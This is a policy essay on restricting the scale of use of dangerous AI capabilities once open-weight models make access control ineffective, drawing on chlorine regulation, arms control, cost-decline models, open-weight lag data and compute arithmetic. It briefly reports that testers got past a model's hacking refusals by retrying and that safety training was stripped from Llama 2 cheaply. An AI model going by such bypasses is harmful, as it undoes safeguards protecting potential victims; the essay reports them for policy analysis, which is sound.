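# Limiting the scale of use of dangerous AI capabilities that are already widely available

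## Access, use and scale: what each kind of rule controls

Governments mostly control dangerous technologies by controlling who can get them. They guard enriched uranium, license explosives and refuse to export certain machines. That approach fails for a capability that anyone can copy at almost no cost. Artificial intelligence now provides the clearest examples, since a model that can help someone break into computer networks may be free to download from a public website. However, while one person can run a downloaded model against one target, running it against every hospital and bank in a country, month after month, takes data centres, staff and money that few organisations outside governments and large firms have. So even after governments have lost control over who holds a capability, they may still be able to agree on usage limits for its largest users.

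An access control is a rule meant to stop some actors from obtaining a capability. A use rule sets out what anyone who has a capability may do with it. A scale limit is a use rule that applies to the amount of use, measured in units, tonnes, people affected or computing power, and leaves small amounts to other laws.

### Chlorine under all three

Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine gas, and swimming pools, food plants and paper mills use it too. The gas can kill the people who handle it, and armies have used it as a weapon.

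Access rules control who may buy a product, such as chlorine gas. In the United States, disinfectants count as pesticides, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes some pesticides as "restricted use". EPA's *Restricted Use Products (RUP) Report* explains that the public cannot buy these, and that only certified applicators, or people working under them, may use them. In 1999 the agency moved chlorine for public pools, paper mills and food plants into that class, citing many poisonings. EPA's *R.E.D. Facts Chlorine gas* (1999) mentions four applicators in Florida who died after applying the gas incorrectly. The agency left chlorine for drinking water, sewage and home pools in the general class, because few accidents were known there and the states already trained and certified waterworks staff. EPA's *Restricted Use Product Summary Report* (2025) lists "Liquid Chlorine", which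 is 99.5% pure. The restriction only partly controls access, and because it depends on where the gas will be used as well as on the buyer's training, in practice it is also partly a rule on use.

The main rule on how people may use chlorine is the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. Member states must ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for purposes the treaty allows, according to *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. But the treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose (the "general-purpose criterion"). The Trench's *When is chlorine a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine becomes one when someone releases it as a method of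 warfare, in an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to harm. States must also make the prohibited acts crimes at home, so courts can try individuals and companies. This rule doesn't cut off anyone's supply of chlorine, but routine inspections check declarations about the listed chemicals and so give little warning about unlisted ones.

Planning Portal's *Hazardous substances consent* explains that a site in England must obtain consent before keeping chlorine at or above a set quantity. *The Planning (Hazardous Substances) Regulations 2015* (2015) set that quantity at 10 tonnes, about eleven of the largest cylinders sold by American suppliers. A site with nine tonnes of chlorine and no other listed substance needs no consent, though ordinary safety law still applies. Thresholds vary with the hazard: 0.1 tonne for arsenic trioxide, 20 for bromine, and 10 to 5,000 for ammonium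 nitrate, depending on its grade. The British thresholds for hydrogen and natural gas are lower than the European ones from which they derive because, according to Scottish Government's *Planning Circular 3/2015* (2015), British sites are likely to store these gases in places where smaller amounts could cause a major accident.

The English rule is an imperfect model for weapons. It is meant to prevent accidents, it applies to the amount a site holds rather than the amount it uses, and exceeding the threshold triggers a review, whereas a treaty might impose a ban. But the legal consequence depends on tonnage and hardly at all on who the owner is, which is what matters for a scale limit.

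### AI models, and who counts as small

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, and has usually learned to do so from examples. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference happens each time someone uses the finished model. Both require compute, meaning computing power and the specialised chips that provide it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first phase of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

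If the developer keeps the weights private, customers use the model through the developer's own service, and the developer can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that publishing the weights permanently ends the developer's ability to do any of this. The model becomes open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help much either. One experiment reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of compute. The developer can still set licence terms, which *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, published by the OECD, notes can govern who may use and share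 a model. A licence is therefore a use rule, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it once the file is on a stranger's machine.

AISI's test results also indicate what use costs. AISI tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Almost anyone can pay for one attempt, but a million would cost about $46 million with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 million with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

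A small actor is an individual, criminal group, armed group or small firm without the means for mass deployment, and mass deployment is use in quantities that only a state or a large firm can sustain. The two definitions depend on each other, and no permanent figure can replace them because the number of attempts an actor can afford depends on the price. A million attempts are too expensive for nearly every criminal group at the higher price, but a rich group could afford them at the lower one. The definition requires sustained use because a gang with hijacked computers might manage a single enormous burst but would find it much harder to keep that up for a year.

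### Where arms control puts its limits

States have faced versions of this choice in arms control. The political theorist Hedley Bull defined arms control as international restraint on armaments policy, covering the level, character, deployment or use of armaments. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, starts from that definition. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), distinguish agreements by the stage in a weapon's life at which the limit applies, so the agreements can be placed in order.

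| Where the limit falls | Example | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the underlying technology | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Access control |
| Possession of the weapon | Bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions | Ban on the finished weapon; the know-how stays free |
| Numbers held | New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, in force until February 2026 | Limit on quantity, applied to arsenals |
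| Use | Ban on lasers designed to blind | Use rule |

Treaties often belong to several of these categories at once. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers possession, transfer and use. Hotlines, notifications and information exchanges, which Project Ploughshares groups as confidence-building measures, fall outside the categories because they don't prohibit anything.

A ban on a technology's spread needs something scarce to withhold, such as enriched uranium. A ban on use doesn't need scarcity, but the parties have to detect breaches, often after the harm is done. The industrial powers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries relied almost entirely on limiting use. They met more than fifteen times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss exploding bullets, gas, submarines and aircraft, and Lamberth and Scharre observe that none of the resulting treaties tried to stop the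 spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. The results were mixed. For instance, the 1907 rule against bombing "undefended" cities assumed that air defences would work much better than they did.

A scale limit on AI would fall between the last two rows. It would require counting what each side does, and there is far less experience with that than with counting what each side has, as New START did with warheads and launchers.

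### When such agreements hold

Lamberth and Scharre explain the record by arguing that an agreement has to be both desirable to the states concerned and feasible.

The desirability of restricting a weapon depends on how its military value compares with its perceived horribleness. Value is high when a weapon works well, reaches targets that nothing else can reach or decides battles. Horribleness covers needless suffering (bullets that leave glass in the body, where X-rays cannot find it), an inability to tell soldiers from civilians, and danger to international stability or to rulers themselves, which is why popes tried to ban the crossbow. Fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind also affects the decision. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical weapons, yet the states that have them keep them, while nearly all states have renounced chemical weapons, which are much less useful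 to them. States are most willing to give up the weapons they need least, and many armed forces expect AI to be very valuable.

Feasibility has four parts:

- **Clarity.** States need to agree on what the rule forbids. Total bans have generally held better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Complicated rules did work in the American–Soviet nuclear treaties, but those had only two parties and governed peacetime arsenals.
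- **Ability to comply.** Britain and Germany both began the Second World War trying to spare each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint was gone within weeks.
- **Verification.** The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. Under the SALT I treaty on nuclear arms each superpower relied on its own intelligence services, and the landmine ban has no formal inspections at all, only a duty to report on the destruction of stocks.
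- **Number of parties.** The fewer countries an agreement needs, the better its chances.

On this account, it matters little whether restraint rests on a formal agreement. The Missile Technology Control Regime, under which countries limit exports of certain missiles, is informal, and the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying neutron bombs without any agreement.

The framework sorts past cases convincingly, but it does not weight its factors, so it is a weaker guide to cases that are still open. Its inputs also change over time. Project Ploughshares notes that armies once thought landmines and cluster bombs indispensable, and argues that negotiating a humanitarian ban can itself lower a weapon's perceived value. Lamberth and Scharre also count only states as parties. When small groups hold a capability too, it has more holders than necessary signatories, and the framework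 gives no rule for deciding whether the extra holders matter.

Lamberth and Scharre expect attempts to "bottle up" AI to fail and regard a ban on all military AI as unworkable, but they think states could prohibit particular applications. Verification worries them most, because an autonomous weapon can look like an ordinary one, and a government could change the software after inspectors leave.

### Deny access, adapt, or regulate use

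Current AI policy debate has three broad positions on capabilities that spread.

The first kind of rule denies access by restricting advanced chips and withholding the weights of dangerous models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued for keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would make the release of open weights depend on demonstrated safety.

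Others accept that a capability will spread and want to use the time before it does to repair software, protect infrastructure and prepare institutions for shocks. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval the adaptation buffer. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

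A third group would regulate use, letting the technology spread while setting standards for what companies and governments do with it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue for this in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They would build on existing bodies and agreements that manage widely available capabilities, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

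Horowitz and Kahn base their case on an account of why nuclear controls work. They describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, whose members supply nuclear material for power stations but refuse it to states that want bombs. Such a cartel must control a good that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. They grant that a few firms dominate the design and manufacture of these chips, but they point to large-scale smuggling into China, Chinese firms' strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms that get more out of weaker hardware. Trained models, unlike chips, are software, which people can copy without limit and companies profit from distributing.

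AI also differs from nuclear fission in two ways that affect what a control could achieve even if it worked. The most consequential use of fission is a weapon, whereas most uses of AI will be commercial, so restricting AI mainly affects harmless users. And even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so there is no single threshold for a regime to defend. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might create such a threshold, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

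Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful about controlling chips. Training a leading model takes so many chips that even a leaky embargo could keep a banned buyer from collecting enough. They make this claim only about training, because running a finished model takes far less compute and an embargo can't control a published model. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which capabilities to control. A chip embargo targets the most advanced models, while Horowitz and Kahn have in mind models that are merely good enough for most business, crime and routine military work. They expect export controls on those models to provide some time before competitors catch up, and they think the policy question is how to use that time.

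## Why a dangerous capability becomes cheap to obtain

A chip embargo may hold back the best current models, but a given level of hacking skill stays just as dangerous after better models surpass it, and its price drops quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the drop with a short formal model.

### How the price falls

The model begins with the money a developer spends on compute for training, written i. Chips turn that money into operations, the single calculations of which training consists, so the number of operations is b = f_h(i). Algorithms turn the operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Substituting for b gives the whole chain:

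p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance means a measured score, such as the share of photographs a model labels correctly. A capability is a real-world problem the model can solve. Performance rises smoothly, but capabilities can appear abruptly, so a developer may predict a model's score quite well and still not foresee which problems it will be able to solve.

Over time, a dollar buys more computing power, and better algorithms need less computing power to reach the same performance, so the two gains multiply. The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The evidence on algorithms comes mostly from image recognition, where researchers halved the operations required for 93% accuracy every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Training a model to that accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.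 Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported the same performance for a tenth of the price.

An example with invented numbers shows who gains from this. Suppose a unit of computation initially costs $1 and a dangerous capability, X, takes a billion units to train. Every four years, chips give four times as many units per dollar and better algorithms cut the units X requires by a factor of 25, so the cost of X falls a hundredfold. A leading laboratory has $1 billion to spend, a mid-sized company has $10 million and a small group has $100,000, and these budgets never change.

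| Year | Units per dollar | Units X requires | Cost of X | Who can train X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 billion | $1 billion | Laboratory |
| 4 | 4 | 40 million | $10 million | Laboratory, company |
| 8 | 16 | 1.6 million | $100,000 | Laboratory, company, small group |

Pilz and colleagues call the fall in the cost of X the access effect. The same progress also lets a developer with a fixed budget train a more capable model, which they call the performance effect. In year 4 the laboratory's $1 billion trains a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start, so by the time the company gets X, the laboratory has a far better model. The company always trails the laboratory by four years, and the small group trails it by eight.

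In practice, the leaders also raise their budgets. The compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010. Big developers also keep some of their algorithmic discoveries to themselves. If the laboratory in the example were spending $10 billion by year 4, the company would need six years to catch up instead of four.

A developer's lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better. Some dangerous capabilities may have a ceiling too. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a known pathogen, a more capable model adds little to the danger, so a latecomer's model that reaches this level is about as dangerous as the leader's.

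### From years to months

In the example, the small group waits eight years because it has to train X itself. In reality, it can wait for someone else to train X and publish the weights. Pilz and colleagues point out that this removes the investment barrier for everyone at once. The delay then depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured that lag on a single index of general ability. For each major open release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The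 leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures of general ability agree fairly well. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is at the upper end of AISI's summer estimate of four to seven months. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones, possibly because public questions end up in training data.

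All these lags start when a closed model goes on the market. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had the same capability in private before then. A company that warned others before release could give them more time to prepare.

Danger can rise even when the lag between closed and open-weight models stays steady. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen in its testing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag has broadly held since the summer, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Comparable ability was therefore available for download within months of the April jumps.

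Running such a model still costs money, but far less than training it. The weights of Kimi K3, for example, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. That is far more than a laptop can hold in memory, so most users have to rent servers or pay someone who has them.

A rival can also copy some of a closed model's ability without access to its weights, by training its own model on the closed model's answers. This is called distillation, and it provides part of the benefit of expensive training for the price of asking questions. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has alleged that Moonshot did this covertly and on a large scale with Anthropic's Fable.

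Withholding chips may also encourage the algorithmic progress that makes a given capability cheaper. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the chip shortage had "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026). Zhang has good reason to describe the shortage this way, but if the claim is even partly true, the embargo has had this effect, and other developers benefit whenever Moonshot publishes its methods.

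### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* centers on the distinction between the best model and a given level of ability. A rule with a frontier target covers the best systems at any given time, which keep getting more expensive. A rule with a fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the American power grid, which keeps getting cheaper to obtain once somebody has reached it. Rules against misuse by terrorists or criminals have fixed-capability targets, even when this is not stated.

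Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear technology in which a small bomb takes less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, inspectors would only need to watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Each year the regime would intrude on more people and achieve less. She thinks AI is developing this way, since a task that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

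Her alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the period when people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biology, her examples include broad-spectrum vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. She stresses that these are sketches by a non-specialist. Companies and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's wide availability or by forecasting it earlier, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

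The proposal's weak point is its short buffer. Four to seven months is enough time to fix a known flaw in a browser, but hospitals and water companies often take years to replace old equipment. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Lee showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users received them.

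Some adaptation has happened. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, looked back on "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. Lambert took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs, but expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. This partly supports Toner's approach, but it also suggests that much of the work begins after the buffer has run out.

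### The case for denying access

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued for nonproliferation. They reasoned that AI will make it easier to attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and that enough people would try. Because societies cannot reliably stop every attempt, and one success might kill thousands or even millions of people, they concluded that attackers must be kept from getting the models.

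One proposal has three measures. Compute security means tracking advanced chips to keep them from the wrong buyers. Information security means protecting the weights of models that people could misuse. Safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack. Together they cover the main ways an attacker could get help from a model: training one, stealing one, or asking one directly.

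Toner accepts the premises about the danger but rejects the conclusion. She doesn't object to any of the measures as part of a wider strategy, and thinks that anyone who wanted to keep a capability from spreading forever would have few other options. But she thinks that is the wrong goal. Export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, and a state that wanted to find every such basement would have to watch almost everybody. She also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation would be content with a delay of a year or two, or worry mainly about AI systems escaping human control, a danger she does not apply her argument to. Her disagreement with those people is partly about wording.

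Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is real, and biology is the hardest case for her side. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers can use their better models to protect everyone else, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models do. But some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so heavily that a better model does not help enough, and they want governments to restrict such capabilities early. Toner concedes that her strategy could fail if several threats arrived at once or if the adaptations proved too difficult.

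Nonproliferation lacks an account of how the restriction would last once training costs had fallen. For biology, DNA screening, which is on Toner's own list, may be a partial solution. It is a form of access control, but it applies to a material that suppliers have to manufacture and ship, and that even a free model cannot provide.

### The debate over open weights

This question is most practical when a developer must decide whether to publish a model's weights, because the decision is made on a particular day and can't be reversed. Refusal training is the main safeguard that survives publication, and it is weak even before anyone tampers with it. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

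Because a published model cannot be withdrawn, a developer must also judge it by what people may later learn to do with it. Toner mentions that a new technique could suddenly make published models much better at hacking.

Defenders of open release reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. This test is sound for a single decision, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already free to download. However, earlier releases set the baseline, and each of them may have passed the same test, so many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no developer had to justify. Comparing an open model with closed ones is also flawed, because a criminal risks losing access to a closed model but not to a downloaded one.

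Openness has considerable benefits. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a phone without signal. AISI adds that users can keep their data on their own systems, that no provider can change or withdraw a model they rely on, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Businesses also benefit. According to Fortune, the delivery company DoorDash uses Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for simpler work.

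Some of these benefits matter more than others in an argument about dangerous models. A cassava model that fits on a phone doesn't help a hacker, so a sensible restriction would not cover it. Large general models that write code well are the difficult cases. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That is plausible, but intruders can use the same skill to find flaws in that software.

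#### Delaying a release

Toner favours the present pattern, in which new capabilities appear first in closed models and later in open ones. The delay gives defenders time to prepare without permanently denying anyone the benefits. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as stuck in "perpetual catch-up", which suggests that much of the delay comes from the leading developers' advantage and would exist without any policy.

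Deliberately delaying open-weight releases is harder, because it works only if all the strongest developers take part. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so an American rule delaying the release of American weights would barely change what an attacker could download. A Chinese rule would matter more, at least while Chinese companies lead.

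#### Removing dangerous material: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also publish a model's weights on time but leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and whose weights it published on 4 November. The company removed hacking-related material from the training text and the simulated environments where the model practised tasks, but kept general programming. It said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

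Moonshot also trained an unfiltered version for comparison and tested both it and the released version on exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Filtering thus removed 9.5 of the 57 percentage points that the new model would have gained over K3, or about a sixth.

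The likely explanation is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot kept and improved. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's general progress to much more training after the initial phase, across hundreds of fields. Filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and less related to everyday tasks, as in parts of virology, but an experiment on hacking can't show that. Anyone with the weights can also continue the training, so a determined user could put some of the missing material back.

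By the marginal-risk test, the release looks defensible. On Moonshot's benchmark, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The filtered Kimi did not raise the best available score, while the unfiltered version would have raised it by almost five points. But the baseline had risen quickly. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, then new, scored 32.2% on a British and American government test in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. About three months later, Moonshot could release a far stronger model and still be careful compared with its competitors.

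### What governments have decided

No major government has banned open weights. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government get access to certain models up to 30 days before their release (Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). In August the White House presented companies with a voluntary testing framework for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The framework left out American open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026), although Xinhua's sources said that an open model might face review later if it made a breakthrough.

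Just over a week later, the administration was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its testing framework after all, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House has not published the framework, so the details are hard to check. Mozilla summarized the summer by saying that Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

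Officials were much stricter about closed models. In July the administration was dictating which companies could use new systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The government was therefore controlling access to models that their makers could still withdraw, while exempting open models, which nobody could withdraw. This makes sense for a policy aimed at the frontier, as long as open models trail it. But it does little to limit any fixed level of hacking ability, which reaches the exempt models a few months later.

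China's main official step is a set of draft export controls from October 2026. AsiaOne reports that they would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft cites risks to critical infrastructure and core government systems. These categories fit specialised products better than a general model that happens to be good at finding flaws. The controls' effect would also depend largely on whether officials counted publishing a model's weights as an export.

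The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts the makers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so increasingly capable models can be trained without reaching the threshold unless the European Commission uses its power to revise it.

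### What access control can still do

Access control can still delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Keeping the weights of the newest models private gives software companies and public agencies a few months' warning, or longer if laboratories share what they see in unreleased models. The delay helps most where a defence exists and people only need time to install it. It helps much less against a threat with no known defence, though even a short delay lets governments tighten control of the physical materials an attacker would need.

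Chip export controls may also keep the number of developers at the frontier small. Toner, like Lamberth and Scharre, considers them realistic for this purpose. She also sees some promise in using controls built into chip firmware to verify agreements between the United States and China. To keep their lead, companies would also have to prevent the theft of their model weights and limit distillation, because export controls do neither.

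Access control cannot take back a model once it is published, and it cannot keep a given level of capability from small actors for much longer than open-weight developers take to match it. Stricter enforcement would extend to smaller and smaller computers and a growing number of harmless people, as in Toner's story of uranium in the soil.

Controls on computing power work better against large users, because running even a free model for millions of people takes data centres, and more of them if each answer uses extra computing power. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments monitor large-scale deployments as well as the training of new models.

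## When harm depends on the amount of use

Monitoring large deployments protects people only if those deployments cause much of the harm. That depends on how harm grows with the number of units in use, such as emails, drones or running copies of a model.

### Three ways harm can grow

Some harm is proportional to use. Each phishing email, which tries to trick someone into giving up a password or money, reaches one inbox, so a million of them do about a million times the harm of one. Threshold harm stays low until use becomes massive, because defences can handle small amounts but not large ones. The standard example is a saturation attack, in which an army sends more drones than air defences can shoot down. Single-use harm needs only one success, such as the release of an engineered pathogen that spreads from person to person.

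Suppose a treaty caps every user at 1,000 units, and a state would otherwise use 100,000. In the invented figures below, the threshold is 10,000 units and the pathogen works the first time.

| Shape of harm | Harm without the cap | Harm with the cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (phishing, surveillance) | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Threshold (saturation attack) | 100,000 | 0 | 100% |
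| Single-use (pathogen) | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |

Among harms that grow in proportion to use, surveillance has the clearest prices. A model that looks at one frame from a camera every ten seconds processes about 3 billion tokens a year, which costs around $315 with a cheap open model. Watching all 100 million security cameras in the United States would therefore cost about $30 billion a year, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. A stalker can afford to watch one camera, but only a government or a very large firm can afford to watch them all. A limit on the number of people anyone may watch would therefore protect nearly everyone and leave the stalker to ordinary criminal law. The harm may grow faster than the number of cameras, since an agency with every feed can follow a person across a city. The high price protects people only for a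 while. If it falls tenfold a year, as the podcast assumes, watching every camera would cost $300 million a year after two years.

Data on drone attacks in Ukraine give only limited support for a threshold above which air defences are saturated. *UAV Saturation and Air Defense Adaptation* (Rázusová, 2026) uses Ukrainian Air Force reports to analyse 907 Russian attacks between September 2022 and April 2026 with Shahed-type drones, cheap aircraft that explode on their targets. Defenders shot down an average of 88% of the drones in small attacks (about 10 drones each), 65% in large ones (about 92) and 72% in the very largest (about 245). The effect of size disappeared once Rázusová controlled for the date. Some drones also miss for other reasons, probably including electronic jamming. Counting those as stopped, an average of 10% to 16% of the drones got through in every size group.

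That is closer to proportional harm. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* also suggests this, reporting that weekly launches rose from about 130 to a peak of about 1,100 within six months of September 2024, and that weekly hits rose nearly tenfold on the year before. There may still be a threshold for one city on one night. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* describes a night in June when the volume overwhelmed Kyiv's defences and 30 targets were hit. Interception rates also leave out the cost of the missiles that defenders use up. A cap on drones would reduce the damage whether harm is proportional or has a threshold. However, Ukraine's defenders kept adapting, so negotiators could not set a cap just below the threshold and expect the threshold to stay the same.

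Defenders' spending matters in cyberspace too. Garfinkel and Dafoe found in 2019 that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits if total investment is low and the defender benefits if it is high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the defender's advantage extends only to organisations that invest in defence. A bank might withstand anything short of a massive campaign, while a clinic with old software might fall to a single gang.

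Pathogens need a closer look, because most attempts to make one would probably fail. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of one, 100 give 63% and 1,000 make it almost certain. Fewer attempts are safer, but a scale limit would stop one state laboratory from making 1,000 attempts while allowing 100 small groups to make ten each, which is just as dangerous. Defenders also cannot count on a cure. Pilz and colleagues fear that better models may not make up for an attacker's advantage in biotechnology, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have that advantage and that AI may increase it. For harms of this kind, governments have to rely on measures such as DNA screening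 and on preparing for an outbreak.

### What mass use of AI requires

The number of copies of a model that someone can run at once is a simple division, which *Counting AGIs* uses to estimate a future population of human-level AI systems:

number of copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides realistic figures for the second term. It models Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Compressed, the weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of three chips. A rack of 72 chips produces about 400,000 tokens a second when requests are short. At 35 tokens a second for each user, that is about 160 copies per chip. Agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools, must keep far more text in memory. The longest requests Epoch AI considers cut output about fortyfold, to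 about four copies per chip.

Compare a small actor with eight chips and a firm with 100,000, before and after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

| | Copies per chip | Small actor, 8 chips | Firm, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 32 | 400,000 |
| After a tenfold gain | 40 | 320 | 4 million |

The firm can run 12,500 times as many copies as the small actor in both rows. (The small actor would do slightly worse in practice, because a basement server runs less efficiently than a full rack.) But the efficiency gain undermines any fixed cap on chips. Suppose a treaty limits each firm to 10,000 chips in order to hold it to 40,000 copies. After the gain, a firm with 10,000 chips can legally run 400,000 copies, as many as the firm with 100,000 chips runs today.

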